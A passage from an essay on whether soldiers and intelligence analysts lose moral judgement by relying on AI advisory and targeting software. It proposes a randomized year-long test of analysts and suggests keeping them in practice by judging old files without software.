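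None of these studies measured moral judgement. A doctor who overlooks a growth has not stopped caring about the patient. Doctors search for growths every working day, whereas a soldier may decide whether to kill only a few times in his life. He therefore has less of a habit to lose, and he can practise fairness and compassion elsewhere, for example when he has to discipline a friend.

The studies bear on the part of moral judgement that involves noticing things. A sentry who relies on software to find raised hands may get worse at looking for them. The studies are much weaker evidence about whether he would still care about what he saw.

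No published study appears to have tested whether soldiers' moral judgement gets worse after months or years of working with such systems. The experiments on cadets with AI advisers measured how the cadets responded to advice, not whether their own judgement declined over time. To detect deskilling, researchers would have to take the adviser away and test the cadets again.

### A test, and ways to stay in practice

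An army could run such a test with its own analysts. It would randomly assign them to three groups for a year. The first would work without software, the second would see the software's recommendation first, and the third would record its own judgement before seeing the recommendation. All the analysts would take the same kind of exam without software at the start, after six months and at the end, with new files on suspects each time. Some files would contain a reason not to attack, such as a bus timetable that explained a man's movements. Experts who did not know which group an analyst belonged to would score the answers.

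The test should include three comparisons:

- To separate moral judgement from eyesight and attention, some questions would only ask analysts to spot a vehicle, while others would give them all the facts and ask what they should do.
- To separate lost skill from skill that people never learned, the test would include both veterans and new recruits.
- To check Hovd's view that virtue carries over from ordinary life, some questions would concern other matters, such as whether to report a comrade for theft.

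If the group that saw recommendations first became worse at spotting vehicles but not at deciding what to do, the problem would be one of perception. Vallor's claim would gain support if the group also made worse decisions when given all the facts, especially if recruits did. Detecting a fall in the share of good answers from 70 to 64 per cent, about as large as the fall in Poland, would take roughly 1,000 independent judgements per group. In practice the army would need more, because answers from the same analyst tend to be similar.

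Armies can give people practice before the results are in. In 2013, the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. An analyst could similarly spend one shift a week judging old files without software. Nobody would act on his answers, so his mistakes would kill no one. He could then compare his answers with what investigators had found about each person. The lieutenant's successor could spend his first months beside an experienced sentry, deciding aloud what he would do about each car while the sentry kept control of the weapon.
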